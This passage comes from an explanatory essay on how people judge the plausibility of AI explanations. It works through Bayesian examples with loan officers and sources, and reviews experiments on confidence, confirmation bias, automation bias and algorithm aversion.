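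If an implausible explanation would lower her belief, a plausible one must raise it at least slightly. Under Bayes' rule, her belief before reading the explanation must equal the average of the beliefs she might hold afterward, weighted by their probabilities. She therefore can't use plausibility only as a filter that may lower her belief but never raise it. In the first table, 72% of cases lead to a belief of 87.5% and 28% to a belief of 25%, which average to her initial 70%.

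But the rise can be very small. If plausible explanations accompanied 99% of right answers and 90% of wrong ones, a plausible explanation would raise an officer's belief in an answer only from 70% to 72%, while an implausible one would cut it to 19%. An officer who rejected answers with implausible explanations would discard only 1% of the right answers, but one who treated every plausible explanation as strong support would be overconfident.

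The formula can also give the probability that the explanation itself is valid. The two rates are then how often valid explanations seem plausible and how often invalid ones do. This probability can differ from the probability that the answer is right, because an AI system may reach a right answer for a bad reason.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a correct belief about what predicts success may give someone no reason to trust one piece of advice more than another. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) describes an employer who uses an AI system to compare two job candidates. The system attributes its prediction for one candidate to a PhD and for the other to a certificate from Coursera, an online course provider. The employer already believes that people with PhDs perform well. The paper hypothesizes that people are more confident in an assessment when its explanation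 matches what they already believe, and warns that the resulting differences in confidence can bias decisions.

Suppose the employer is right about PhDs and the system gives both candidates a 70% chance of performing well. If its predictions are equally accurate for both kinds of candidate, they already account for the value of the PhD. If the employer then became more confident in the candidate with the PhD, she would be counting it twice. Her belief is useful only if it adds information that the system's prediction doesn't already reflect, such as that this PhD is in exactly the right field.

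### Where "only" is too strong

The officer's mental model doesn't have to be fully valid, because agreement between two fallible judges can be good evidence. Suppose she and the AI system each judge whether 100 applicants will repay, and each gets 70 right. Suppose also that an explanation seems plausible to her when the system's answer agrees with hers. This simplifies how people read explanations, but it shows the effect of shared errors.

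| | Both right | Both wrong | Cases in which they agree | Share right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They make errors independently | 49 | 9 | 58 | 84% |
| They share 20 of their 30 errors | 60 | 20 | 80 | 75% |
| They share all their errors | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |

Suppose an officer and a system each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, agreement raises the chance that the system is right from 70% to 84%. Even if the officer were right only 60% of the time, agreement would raise that chance to 78%. If they share all their errors, they always agree, and she learns nothing from the agreement. An officer who finds nearly all of a system's explanations plausible could therefore be working with an excellent system or with one that makes all the same errors she does.

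An explanation can help people judge whether an answer is correct without being valid. In Jacovi and Goldberg's thought experiment, the highlighting looked silly only when the answer was wrong. It was perfect evidence about the answer but no evidence about the system's reasoning.

Occasionally, when several independent witnesses give the same report, an implausible claim deserves more confidence than a plausible one. The philosophers Bovens and Hartmann call this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning in *Testimony*, a chapter of their book *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003).

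For example, suppose that two witnesses to a theft name the same suspect. Each is equally likely to have seen the thief or to be guessing at random, and neither knows what the other said. If there were two equally likely suspects, the agreement would raise the probability that the named suspect is guilty from 50% to 90%. If there were a hundred, it would raise it from 1% to 99%. With a hundred suspects, the accusation is much less plausible to begin with, but two people guessing would hardly ever pick the same one.

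Similarly, if two AI systems both warned the officer about people who apply after midnight, their agreement would be harder to attribute to chance because the reason is so odd. The agreement supports the explanation only if the systems are independent, since two systems trained on the same faulty records could easily learn the same strange rule.

### Judging the source by its message

People also use what a source tells them to decide how far to trust it next time. Suppose a listener is 80% sure that a local firm is in financial trouble, and she hears about it from a source she doesn't know. She thinks the source is equally likely to be reliable (right 90% of the time) or random (right half the time).

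A reliable source can agree with her in two ways. Either she is right and so is the source, or she is wrong and the source makes the same mistake:

P(agrees | reliable) = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A random source agrees half the time. Since the two kinds of source were equally likely, the chance that one that agrees with her is reliable is

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.50) ≈ 0.60

and the chance that one that disagrees with her is reliable is

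0.26 / (0.26 + 0.50) ≈ 0.34

She should also revise her belief in the claim, to about 90% if the source agrees with her and 63% if it disagrees. So if the source tells her that the firm is healthy, she should become less sure of her own view and trust the source less.

This is a variation on a model by Bovens and Hartmann, in which a reliable source is never wrong and an unreliable one answers at random. In their model, disagreement would further reduce the chance that the source is reliable, to 29%.

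None of these calculations depends on whether the listener is right. If the firm is actually healthy, a reliable source will contradict her nine times in ten, and a random one five times in ten. On average, she will end up giving the reliable source a 37% chance of being reliable and the random one a 47% chance. She trusts the better source less, even though she reasoned correctly, because her 80% belief happened to be false.

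### Do people judge sources this way?

Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that the content of a claim affects how reliable people think its source is. In one experiment, 131 people read about characters such as Michael, who was a clinical nurse specialist in one version and a drug addict in another, and rated each character's reliability from 0 to 10. They then read a claim from the same character and rated him again. Some read an expected claim, such as that drinking plenty of fluids is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Others read an unexpected one, such as that Valium is one of the best remedies.

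Expected claims raised the reliability ratings by an average of 0.45 points, and unexpected ones lowered them by 1.12. A similar imbalance appears in the calculation above, where agreement adds about 10 percentage points to the source's reliability and disagreement subtracts about 16. The listener expected agreement, so she learns less from it. The match is rough because a rating of 6 out of 10 is not a 60% probability. Asking people to rate the same character twice may also have encouraged them to change their answer. In another experiment, Collins and colleagues tested how a source's first claim affected the impact of its second, without explicitly mentioning reliability. They concluded from the whole series of experiments that people spontaneously revise their view of a source.

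A surprising message shouldn't always count against its source. As *low prior probability and witness reliability* points out, if an improbable report were enough to make a witness less reliable, anyone who announced the result of a fair lottery would lose credibility. Suppose a friend reports which of a million tickets won. That ticket had a one-in-a-million chance of winning, but a careless friend was no more likely to name it than a careful one, so the report isn't evidence of whether the friend is careful.

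The same test applies to explanations. A reason such as "applied after midnight" should lower the officer's trust in the AI system only if a faulty system would be more likely to give it than a sound one. She may feel that this is the case, since a sound system should mostly find familiar patterns. But a system will sometimes surprise her precisely because it predicts default better than she does.

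### Does judging sources by their messages work?

Hahn, Merdes and von Sydow (2018), in *How good is your evidence and how would you know?*, used computer simulations to compare ways of estimating how good one's evidence is. One is to check a source's past reports against what happened, as when doctors compare pregnancy test results with later births. The other is to check the reports against what one already believes. People have to use the second method when they can't find out the truth. Merdes (2018), in *Expectation-Based Bayesian Belief Revision*, gives the example of a criminal trial, in which the court usually has to decide whether to believe a witness without definite evidence of the witness's reliability.

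*The Temporal Dynamics of Belief-based Updating of Epistemic Trust* (von Sydow, Merdes and Hahn, 2019) reports simulations in which each agent received ten reports from one source about whether a hypothesis was true. Some agents revised their trust in the source after every report, according to how well the report fitted their current belief. Others began with the same trust, 0.66, and never changed it. The paper describes the results as disastrous for the first strategy. The agents that revised their trust ended up with beliefs about as accurate as those of the agents that didn't, and slightly less accurate when the source was much better than chance.

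The results improved when the agents knew beforehand how often hypotheses of that kind were true. In that case, the agents that revised their trust did somewhat better than those that did not, although both strategies still produced large errors under many conditions. This fits the four combinations, since checking advice against one's beliefs helps more when the beliefs are accurate.

Over longer periods, revising trust in sources can divide a group. Von Sydow and colleagues simulated networks of 50 agents over 50 rounds, in which the hypothesis the agents were judging was always true. With a source that was right 66% of the time, agents that talked to each other and revised their trust approached the truth quickly at first, but agents with fixed trust later overtook them. Some networks whose agents revised their trust split into lasting camps with opposite beliefs. If a source repeatedly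 contradicted an agent, the agent could decide that the source was wrong more often than right, and then count each further contradiction as support for its own view.

People sometimes treat sources like this too. In another experiment, Collins and colleagues asked 99 people to rate how convincing a claim was before and after learning who had made it. A reliable source raised the rating by 1.84 points out of 10, but an unreliable one lowered it by 0.72. If the participants had thought the unreliable sources were guessing, their ratings should have stayed the same.

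The strategy also gives sources a reason to tell people what they expect to hear. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) presents an economic model of news firms whose customers can't be sure which firms are good. The customers are Bayesian, so they infer that a firm is better when its reports match their prior beliefs. Firms respond by slanting their reports towards those beliefs, even though this can make everyone in the market worse off, including customers. The model predicts less slant when customers also get independent evidence of what happened. A company that wants people to trust its AI system could have a similar reason to prefer explanations that match what those people already believe.

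### A sound inference from a wrong assumption

The officer who was 87.5% confident when she should have been 70% confident applied Bayes' rule correctly. Her error was to assume that wrong answers would come with plausible explanations 30% of the time, when the true figure was 90%. In this sense, the plausibility heuristic can be rational and still make people overconfident.

The officer's assumption might have been reasonable. When a colleague recommends turning down an applicant, she can often tell from his reasons whether he has read the file, because someone who hasn't will tend to be vague. Years of such conversations could teach her that good reasons usually come with good advice. But an LLM can write a fluent explanation for any answer, so its explanations for good and bad advice may differ much less than a person's would.

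She also needs to know how often the system is right overall, which people often overestimate. If she assumed 90% instead of 70%, and kept her mistaken estimate of 30%, a plausible explanation would leave her 96% confident in an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

How harshly we judge her should depend on whether she had a good chance to find out that her assumptions were wrong. She might seem to have had that chance after a few hundred loans.

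### Why experience may not correct the assumption

In their 1978 article *Confidence in Judgment*, Einhorn and Hogarth tried to explain why people remain so confident in judgements that research has shown to be poor. They argued that people learn from the outcomes they see, which can be encouraging even when the judgement behind them is worthless.

One reason is that people rarely see what would have happened if they had decided differently. Suppose that 80 of every 100 applicants would repay a loan, and that the loan officer has no ability to tell which. She approves 50, and 40 of them repay. About 40 of the 50 she turned down would have repaid too, but she doesn't see that, so her record looks good. Einhorn and Hogarth add that people tend to remember how often something happened and neglect how often it didn't, so she may think of her 40 successes without asking what to compare them with.

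For AI advice, this gap can hide the cases that would show the officer her mistakes. Take 100 high-risk ratings, of which 70 are right, and suppose again that plausible explanations accompany 90% of both right and wrong ratings. The officer turns down the 90 applicants whose explanations seem plausible and never finds out that 27 of them would have repaid. She lends to the other ten because the explanations seem implausible, and seven of them default. She might reasonably learn from these seven to overrule the system less often. She might also conclude that the system is even better than she thought, because her records don't show which rejected applicants would have repaid.

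Acting on a judgement can also make it come true. Einhorn and Hogarth describe a waiter who thinks he can predict which customers will tip well and gives those customers better service. They do tip more, but perhaps only because of the service. A bank could similarly cause defaults it predicts by charging high-risk borrowers more interest, which makes their loans harder to repay. Hogarth et al. (2015) describe a physician who diagnosed typhoid by feeling patients' tongues, and whose predictions kept coming true because he was spreading the disease with his hands.

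Hogarth et al. call a learning environment "kind" when the information people learn from closely matches the situation in which they will use it, and "wicked" when it doesn't. Li and Steyvers's participants, who got feedback after every trial, were in a very kind environment. The loan officer may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and she will probably never learn whether the people she rejects would have repaid.

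The waiter and the bank could test their judgement by experiment. The waiter could give poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he doesn't, and the bank could lend to a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Both would have to accept some losses, and Einhorn and Hogarth note that people may choose not to.

*Belief in the unstructured interview* describes how the Texas legislature unintentionally ran a version of this experiment in 1979, when it made the University of Texas Medical School at Houston admit 50 more applicants late in the season. The school had already rejected these applicants, largely because of impressions from unstructured interviews. By the end of medical school and a year of postgraduate training, they did not differ meaningfully from the students originally chosen in drop-out rates, academic or clinical performance,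 or honours. Without the new law, the interviewers would have seen only how the students they had picked turned out, and most of those presumably became good doctors.

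## Does an explanation that matches prior beliefs make people more confident?

If people judge advice by how plausible its explanation is, they should be more confident when the explanation matches what they already believed. In the studies that tested this, they usually are. But much of the difference seems to arise because explanations that clash with people's beliefs lower their confidence. A matching explanation often raises confidence only a little compared with no explanation.

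Few studies both measured people's beliefs beforehand and included a group that received the advice without an explanation. The study that came closest measured changes in belief rather than confidence.

### Employment counsellors

In Wan and colleagues' work with employment counsellors, decisions got worse when an explanation conflicted with a counsellor's beliefs. Charles Wan, Rodrigo Belo and Leid Zejnilović report a corresponding finding about confidence in *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, the paper with the example of the PhD and the Coursera certificate.

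The experiment ran from October 2019 to June 2020 at six job centres of a public employment agency in Europe. When a jobseeker registered, a counsellor saw an AI system's rating (low, medium or high) of that person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more. The counsellor kept or overrode the rating, then scored their confidence in the final assessment from 1 to 5. At three of the centres, counsellors also saw the six features that contributed most to the system's rating according to SHAP. These were the six that raised the risk most for a high rating, the six that lowered it most for a low rating, and three of each for a medium rating.

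The researchers inferred the counsellors' beliefs from their final ratings instead of asking about them. They used LASSO regression, a statistical method that predicts an outcome from many features but applies a penalty for relying on them. As the penalty increases, the weaker features drop out. The researchers increased it until seven remained, including the jobseeker's age, past long-term unemployment and receipt of a social integration subsidy. They treated these seven as the "strong causes" in the counsellors' mental models.

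The overlap score for each case was the number of strong causes among the six SHAP features. The researchers could calculate it even at centres where counsellors saw no explanations, because SHAP selects six features whether or not a counsellor sees them. They took the difference in confidence between high-overlap and low-overlap cases at the centres with explanations, then subtracted the same difference at the centres without them. This is meant to remove any effect of high-overlap cases being easier or harder to judge.

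Confidence was 0.284 points higher in cases with four or more matches than in cases with none. The difference was 0.078 points when the comparison cases had at most one match, and 0.028 when they had at most two. The 0.028 difference passed the usual 5% significance threshold in only one of the researchers' two tests. Even the largest difference is only about 7% of the scale's range.

### Where the extra confidence comes from

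The paper's regression results also give the average confidence in each group, which shows what lies behind the 0.284.

| | No matches | Four or more matches |
|---|---|---|
| Without explanations | 3.878 | 3.734 |
| With explanations | 3.628 | 3.768 |
| Effect of the explanation | −0.250 | +0.034 |

In the bottom row, explanations with no matches lowered confidence by 0.25 points, while explanations with four or more matches raised it by only 0.034. The drop makes up nearly nine tenths of the 0.284 difference between the two effects.

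All three estimates include the same 0.034 and differ only in the comparison cases. Explanations with at most one match lowered confidence by 0.044, which gives an estimate of 0.034 + 0.044 = 0.078. Explanations with at most two matches raised it by 0.006, which gives 0.034 − 0.006 = 0.028. The estimated effect shrinks because explanations with one or two matches barely reduced confidence. Cases with no matches were probably uncommon, since their estimate has a much larger standard error.

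On these figures, an unfamiliar explanation made the counsellors doubt their assessment, while a familiar one left them about as confident as they would have been with no explanation.

A second analysis complicates this. It covered only cases in which counsellors had overridden the system, and it counted how many features in the explanation matched those that typically led counsellors to override. When counsellors had raised the system's rating, an explanation with at least two matches made them about 0.18 points more confident than no explanation did. When they had lowered the rating, a matching explanation made them about 0.02 points less confident. The counsellors who raised the rating had become more confident in an answer that contradicted the AI system, so a familiar reason may have strengthened their own view without making them trust the advice. The explanations could also have changed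 which ratings counsellors chose to override, so the cases with and without explanations may not be comparable.

### How far to trust the result

The researchers randomised job centres because they couldn't technically randomise counsellors. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even if the actual choice produced the largest effect of all 20, that would happen by chance one time in 20. The paper gives probabilities below 1% for the two larger estimates because the researchers reshuffled individual assessments in their test, as though each had been randomised separately. They argue that differences between centres can't explain the result, since the effect grows as the gap in overlap widens. But counsellors at some centres may simply have reacted differently to unusual cases, which this argument doesn't rule out.

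A more basic problem is that the counsellors made their decisions after seeing the AI system's rating. If a counsellor accepted every rating without thinking, the regression would measure the system's logic instead of the counsellor's, and the explanations would appear to match the counsellor's beliefs. The researchers acknowledge that, strictly speaking, they are measuring the combined judgement of the system and the counsellor, but they assume that it is close to the counsellor's own. At the centres with explanations, counsellors may also have relied on a feature because they had just seen it in the display.

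The overlap score is also crude. It uses one list of strong causes for all the counsellors, though individuals surely differed. Three of the seven causes are versions of age, so one belief about older workers could count as several matches.

Finally, the researchers claim that the extra confidence was unwarranted, but they can't show this because they didn't measure whether the more confident assessments were right more often.

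### Investors who preferred the reasons to the advice

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, studied people's beliefs before, during and after they saw explanations. In the first experiment, 607 members of the public played an investment game. Each had 10 units of money and could keep them or lend them to a borrower, who could then keep everything or repay 10 units. The researchers doubled any repayment, so the investor received 20. The investors saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how patient, competitive and agreeable the borrower was. They made 10 decisions alone, made 20 with an AI system's predictions, and then repeated the first 10 alone. Some saw LIME explanations alongside the predictions.

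The explanations did not increase investors' general trust in the system. Investors who saw them expected its predictions to be right 71.8% of the time, compared with 70.6% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Those who saw the explanations also gave the predictions 26.8% less weight in their decisions.

Investors picked out particular reasons from the explanations. They were initially somewhat wary of competitive borrowers and favoured patient ones. The explanations supported both views, and investors came to rely on both traits more. In the last stage, after the explanations were removed, they still gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight. They had originally relied most on agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it 45% less weight while they could see the explanations, then went back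 to relying on it as before.

This selective learning cost the investors money. When the system predicted that some of the most competitive borrowers would repay, investors with explanations overruled it in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for investors without explanations. Investors with explanations made the right decision about these borrowers 53.5% of the time, compared with 78.9% for those without. The system's predictions already accounted for competitiveness, but the investors counted it again. Across all borrowers, accuracy was 57.5% with explanations and 63.1% without.

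So a reason that matches people's prior beliefs can make them rely less on the advice it comes with. The plausibility heuristic predicts that people will be more likely to accept the advice if they treat the explanation as a whole. These investors instead picked out the reason they already believed and acted on that.

However, the comparison between confirmed and contradicted beliefs is rough because it depends on a few traits, and the system gave the most weight to the two that confirmed investors' views. Investors might have responded to long bars on the chart whatever they had believed beforehand.

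### Property experts and their sliders

Bauer and colleagues dealt with that problem in their second experiment by asking people for their beliefs directly. They had 153 property professionals use sliders to show how much they thought the city, a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district each added to or subtracted from an apartment's asking price per square metre. The professionals then priced eight apartments without help, with an AI system's predictions, or with predictions and SHAP explanations. Afterwards they set the sliders again.

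Experts who saw explanations changed their slider settings by an average of €299, compared with €165 for those who saw only predictions and €166 for those who had no help.

To measure the pull of the explanations, the researchers treated each expert's final belief as a weighted mixture:

final belief = a × first belief + (1 − a) × explanation

If a is 1, the expert ignores the explanation, and if a is 0, she adopts it completely. They estimated the weights by regression and let the explanation's weight differ depending on whether it confirmed the expert's initial belief. They counted an explanation as confirming if it had the same sign as that belief, for example if a balcony raised the price according to both. Explanations were confirming in 49.6% of cases.

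The table shows how much higher an expert's final belief was, on average, for every extra €100 in the SHAP value.

| Expert's first belief | Explanation contradicted it | Explanation confirmed it |
|---|---|---|
| All beliefs | €30 | €47 |
| Held with low confidence | €34 | €45 |
| Held with high confidence | €15 | €45 |

Overall, explanations that confirmed a belief influenced people more than explanations that contradicted it. Confirming explanations affected high-confidence and low-confidence beliefs equally, but contradicting explanations moved high-confidence beliefs less than half as much as low-confidence ones. For low-confidence beliefs, the difference between the effects of confirming and contradicting explanations was small enough to be due to chance.

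Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias because, they argue, a Bayesian would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it confirmed her beliefs. That is true if she already knows how reliable the explanation is. If she doesn't, she should take a surprising explanation as a sign that it may be unreliable, as the listener did when the source said that a troubled firm was healthy. She should also discount it more the surer she was of her beliefs, which is roughly what the experts did. The asymmetry may therefore be a reasonable response to an unfamiliar system, though it would also lead a confident expert to discount explanations that are right when she is wrong.

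The sign test also counts an expert as confirmed if she thinks a balcony adds €50 and sees a SHAP value of €1,500, although the explanation implies that her estimate was far too low. And the measured changes are in what experts believed about apartments. An expert could adopt the system's view of balconies without becoming any more confident in its price predictions.

### Discovering that the AI system works differently

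*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports two experiments on a different kind of confidence, people's belief in their own ability to do a task. Participants chose which cases to handle themselves and which to delegate to an AI system, without first seeing its predictions. Before choosing, some saw charts of how the system's predictions generally rose or fell with each feature, along with three worked examples.

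In the first experiment, 149 German estate agents had to estimate asking prices to within 10%. Without explanations, they expected to succeed 54.2% of the time but did so only 10.8% of the time. With explanations, they expected to succeed 43.7% of the time and did so 14.4% of the time. Their overconfidence fell from 43.3 percentage points to 29.3, mainly because they were less confident. Their expectations of the AI system's accuracy did not change significantly.

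The second experiment used loans much like the loan officer's, and its analysis covered 152 people working in finance and insurance. Explanations reduced overconfidence from 11.8 points to 4.2. The researchers also split the loans into harder and easier ones, based on how often people in an earlier study had predicted repayment correctly.

| | Accuracy in the earlier study | Confidence without explanations | Confidence with explanations |
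|---|---|---|---|
| Harder loans | 46.2% | 67.5% | 61.0% |
| Easier loans | 80.5% | 69.8% | 66.2% |

The gap in confidence between easier and harder loans grew from 2.3 points to 5.2, so people became slightly better at recognising which loans they would get wrong. But this was still much smaller than the 34-point gap in accuracy. People were already underconfident on the easier loans, and the explanations increased their underconfidence.

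After seeing the charts, participants rated from 1 to 7 how similar the system's way of making predictions was to their own. Those who gave a 6 or 7 were hardly more confident than people who saw no explanations, apart from a small and statistically weak rise on the easier loans. Those who gave lower ratings were clearly less confident. As at the job centres, explanations that conflicted with people's own reasoning lowered their confidence, while explanations that matched it did little to raise it.

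The evidence for this last point is weaker than for the overall effect. The researchers compared a selected subset of the people who saw explanations with everyone who didn't. People who doubt their own judgement may be more likely to say that an AI system's approach is unlike theirs, and they would have been less confident anyway. A better test would give some participants an explanation designed to match their stated beliefs and others one designed to clash with them.

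Contradiction had the weaker effect in one set of experiments with property professionals and the stronger effect in the other, but differences between the experiments may explain this. *Knowing (Not) to Know* suggests that its charts showed people the system's logic as a whole, whereas Bauer and colleagues' participants saw reasons for one prediction at a time. The experiments also measured different outcomes. An estate agent can keep her beliefs about balconies and still become less confident that she can price an apartment.

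Losing confidence helped these participants because most of them were overconfident. Someone who already underrates her own judgement would become less well calibrated if a system's explanation conflicted with it, and she might hand over cases that she would have got right.

### What people say while they decide

None of these experiments shows what people were thinking when they accepted or rejected an explanation. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people to think aloud. Some judged from a short profile whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, and others guessed a person's profession from an online biography. They judged every case alone first, and later saw the same cases with an AI system's prediction and an explanation. For half the cases, the explanation was feature-based and made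 with LIME.

In 31 cases with feature-based explanations, the participant had answered correctly on their own and the system was wrong. Participants gave up their correct answer in 18 of these cases. In six of the 18, they found the explanation agreeable, sometimes after considering only a few of the features, which is the plausibility heuristic or something very close to it.

In another eight cases, participants said they had little sense of the answer and deferred to the system. One participant, who knew little about the occupation in question, studied a feature-based explanation for a long time and said that it "doesn't seem unbelievable to me". She knew so little that could contradict the explanation that she would have accepted almost any other. Plausibility can't account for the remaining four cases, in which participants disagreed with the explanation, for instance because the highlighted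 words seemed meaningless, but followed the prediction anyway.

Participants could also make an explanation fit by changing how they read the case. When the system predicted "professor" but highlighted medical words, one person decided the subject could be a medical professor and accepted both the prediction and the explanation.

People sometimes rejected good advice because they disagreed with the explanation. When the participant and the system had both been right, participants switched to a wrong answer in six of 95 cases with feature-based explanations, mainly because they objected to a detail such as the exact weight of a feature.

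Chen and colleagues describe their numbers as exploratory, and most of their participants had worked with machine learning. The study also had no group that saw predictions without explanations. The prediction alone might therefore have caused some of the 18 lost answers, and people may have mentioned an agreeable explanation only after deciding to follow the prediction.

### Matching advice and matching reasons

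When Chen and colleagues' participants had a strong hunch that agreed with the prediction, they decided quickly and sometimes didn't look at the explanation. The prediction itself reassured them. This is a problem for every study of matching explanations, because an explanation that fits a person's beliefs usually comes with advice that fits them too.

Agreement with the advice can be enough to raise confidence. According to *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), pathologists who had made an initial error were more confident on average when an AI system's estimate agreed with the error than when it didn't. The job centre experiment partly controls for this effect, since counsellors without explanations also saw the system's ratings.

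Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, varied the advice and the reasons separately. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas with replies from three AI advisors. One dilemma was whether to go to a friend's birthday party or stay at home and prepare for a work presentation. For someone who put caring for others above achievement, the first advisor recommended the party because being there would show that she cared. The second also recommended the party, but its reason was that going would be good for her reputation. The third recommended staying at home because caring for a friend over the years also means not wearing yourself out.

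When participants chose which advisor they would want to ask about a similar decision, they picked the first 31% of the time, the second 29% and the third 40%. The first two gave the same advice, so the 1.9-percentage-point difference between them shows the effect of matching reasons. The data are compatible with anything from a 3.7-point disadvantage to a 7.2-point advantage.

The popularity of the third advisor is harder to interpret. There was no fourth advisor who recommended the other option for reasons that didn't match, so participants may have liked hearing their own values used to support a different choice, or just the choice itself. Park and colleagues also inferred each person's preferred option from the questionnaire, so some participants may actually have preferred the other one. Choosing an advisor for a moral dilemma is also quite different from being confident that a loan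 applicant will default. Still, the small difference between the first two advisors suggests that matching reasons do not always make advice more appealing when the advice is the same.

### Explanations can change what seems plausible

An explanation can also change the prior beliefs people use to judge it. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues tested this in *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) with common-sense questions, for which nearly everyone has a mental model. One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the right answer was the bedroom.

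The researchers took 100 such questions from two collections, one about social situations and one about general knowledge. Each question had the right answer and one wrong answer, and the researchers had the LLM GPT-4o write one argument for and one against each answer. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The table shows the average ratings. The ratings for answers without an argument come from an earlier study.

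| | Right answer | Wrong answer | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social questions, no argument | 4.10 | 2.34 | 1.76 |
| Social questions, argument in favour | 3.84 | 2.81 | 1.03 |
| General questions, no argument | 4.35 | 2.41 | 1.94 |
| General questions, argument in favour | 3.91 | 2.86 | 1.05 |

Supporting arguments made wrong answers seem more plausible but right answers seem less plausible. The gap in plausibility between them shrank by more than 40% in both collections. Palta and colleagues suggest that people expect others not to argue for the obvious. Someone who reads a paragraph explaining why a bedroom is a plausible place to listen to the radio may infer that there is some doubt about it.

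Arguments against an answer again had a larger effect than arguments for it. They lowered the ratings of right answers by 1.39 points on the social questions and 1.08 on the general ones, and the ratings of wrong answers by about half a point. However, right answers started near the top of the scale, so their ratings had little room to rise.

Different people rated the answers with and without arguments, so the figures don't measure whether any one person changed her mind. For the social questions, the overall shift in ratings after supporting arguments was small enough to be due to chance (p = 0.069), but that test pooled right and wrong answers, whose ratings moved in opposite directions. The experiment shows that reasons can alter what seems plausible, but people rated only the answers, so we don't know how plausible they found the reasons.

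Palta and colleagues didn't test whether the change lasts, but Bauer and colleagues' experiment with property experts provides some evidence that it can. At the end of the experiment, each expert priced one more apartment without help, in Chemnitz, an eastern German city with a very different housing market from Frankfurt or Cologne. The earlier explanations had linked a high share of Green voters to higher prices in those two western cities. For a Chemnitz district with few Green voters, experts who had seen the explanations gave an average price of €3,140 per square metre, compared with €5,141 among those who had seen only predictions. For a district with many Green voters, the averages were €6,092 and €4,600, though the second difference is statistically weaker.

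Learning the rule did not make the experts more accurate. An expert who now saw an explanation based on Green voters in Chemnitz would probably find it plausible, partly because she had learned to do so from an AI system.

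## How does it differ from automation bias and algorithm aversion?

The plausibility heuristic can lead a loan officer to accept a wrong rating from an AI system or reject a right one, but only if she looks at the reasons for the rating and compares them with what she believes. Automation bias and algorithm aversion can cause these mistakes even if she doesn't read the reasons. With automation bias, she may accept a wrong rating because she assumes the system went through the file properly. With algorithm aversion, she may reject a right rating because last month the system passed an applicant who then defaulted.

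### Automation bias

In the 1990s, the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka studied what happens when computers take over part of the work of monitoring an aircraft. *Automation Bias*, a paper they wrote with colleagues, uses the term for errors people make when automated cues become "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". People make an omission error when they miss a problem because the computer didn't alert them to it. They make a commission error when they follow a wrong instruction from the computer without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

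In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment with both kinds of error. Eighty students used a joystick to keep an aircraft symbol on a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge went into the red or the aircraft passed a marked point, and there were 100 such events. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and told them what to press. They knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map never did.

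The aid failed to announce six of the events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. Students followed it 3.92 times on average (65%), and only one student never did. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 of the 100 events compared with 84 for those without it, because the aid was usually right.

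The students underestimated the aid, thinking that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. But those who made more errors were more likely to agree that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the gauges and map.

Professional pilots made the same kind of mistake. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that virtually all the pilots in a set of simulated flights shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the researchers had reminded them of five other signs of fire to look for. Afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

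The plausibility heuristic can't explain the students' errors. The aid gave them instructions without reasons, and when they made omission errors, it had given them no advice. They could also have checked the aid by glancing at a gauge, whereas the loan officer's check would take an afternoon.

The experiment is weaker evidence that people follow advice *because* it comes from a machine. Skitka compared students who had an automated aid with students who had no help, so we don't know whether a human assistant calling out the events would have made the students just as careless. Some of Skitka's explanations, such as social loafing (putting in less effort when others share the task), apply to human helpers too. In a follow-up with 48 pairs and 48 individuals, adding a second crew member did not reduce either kind of error.

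### Algorithm appreciation and aversion

In experiments published in 2019, Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore tested whether a machine source matters by giving people identical advice and changing only who it supposedly came from. People gave more weight to a numerical estimate when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than another person. The preference weakened when people had to choose between the algorithm's estimate and their own. Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, describe this "algorithm appreciation" as the opposite of algorithm aversion, and note that it may or may not be a mistake.

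*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the best-known experiments on aversion. In the first, 361 people predicted business school students' percentile ranks among their classmates. In a practice stage, one group made 15 predictions and learned the true results, a second saw an algorithm's predictions and the true results, a third did both, and a fourth skipped the stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the algorithm's would determine a cash bonus, and later rated their confidence in each from 1 to 5.

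| What people had seen | Confidence in the algorithm | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| No predictions | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Only their own | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Only the algorithm's | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

People who had not seen the algorithm at work were more confident in it than in themselves, which fits Logg and colleagues' findings. Those who had seen it at work were about half a point less confident in it and less likely to bet on it. Seeing their own errors barely changed people's confidence in themselves, although they were wrong by 27 percentiles on average and the algorithm by 22.

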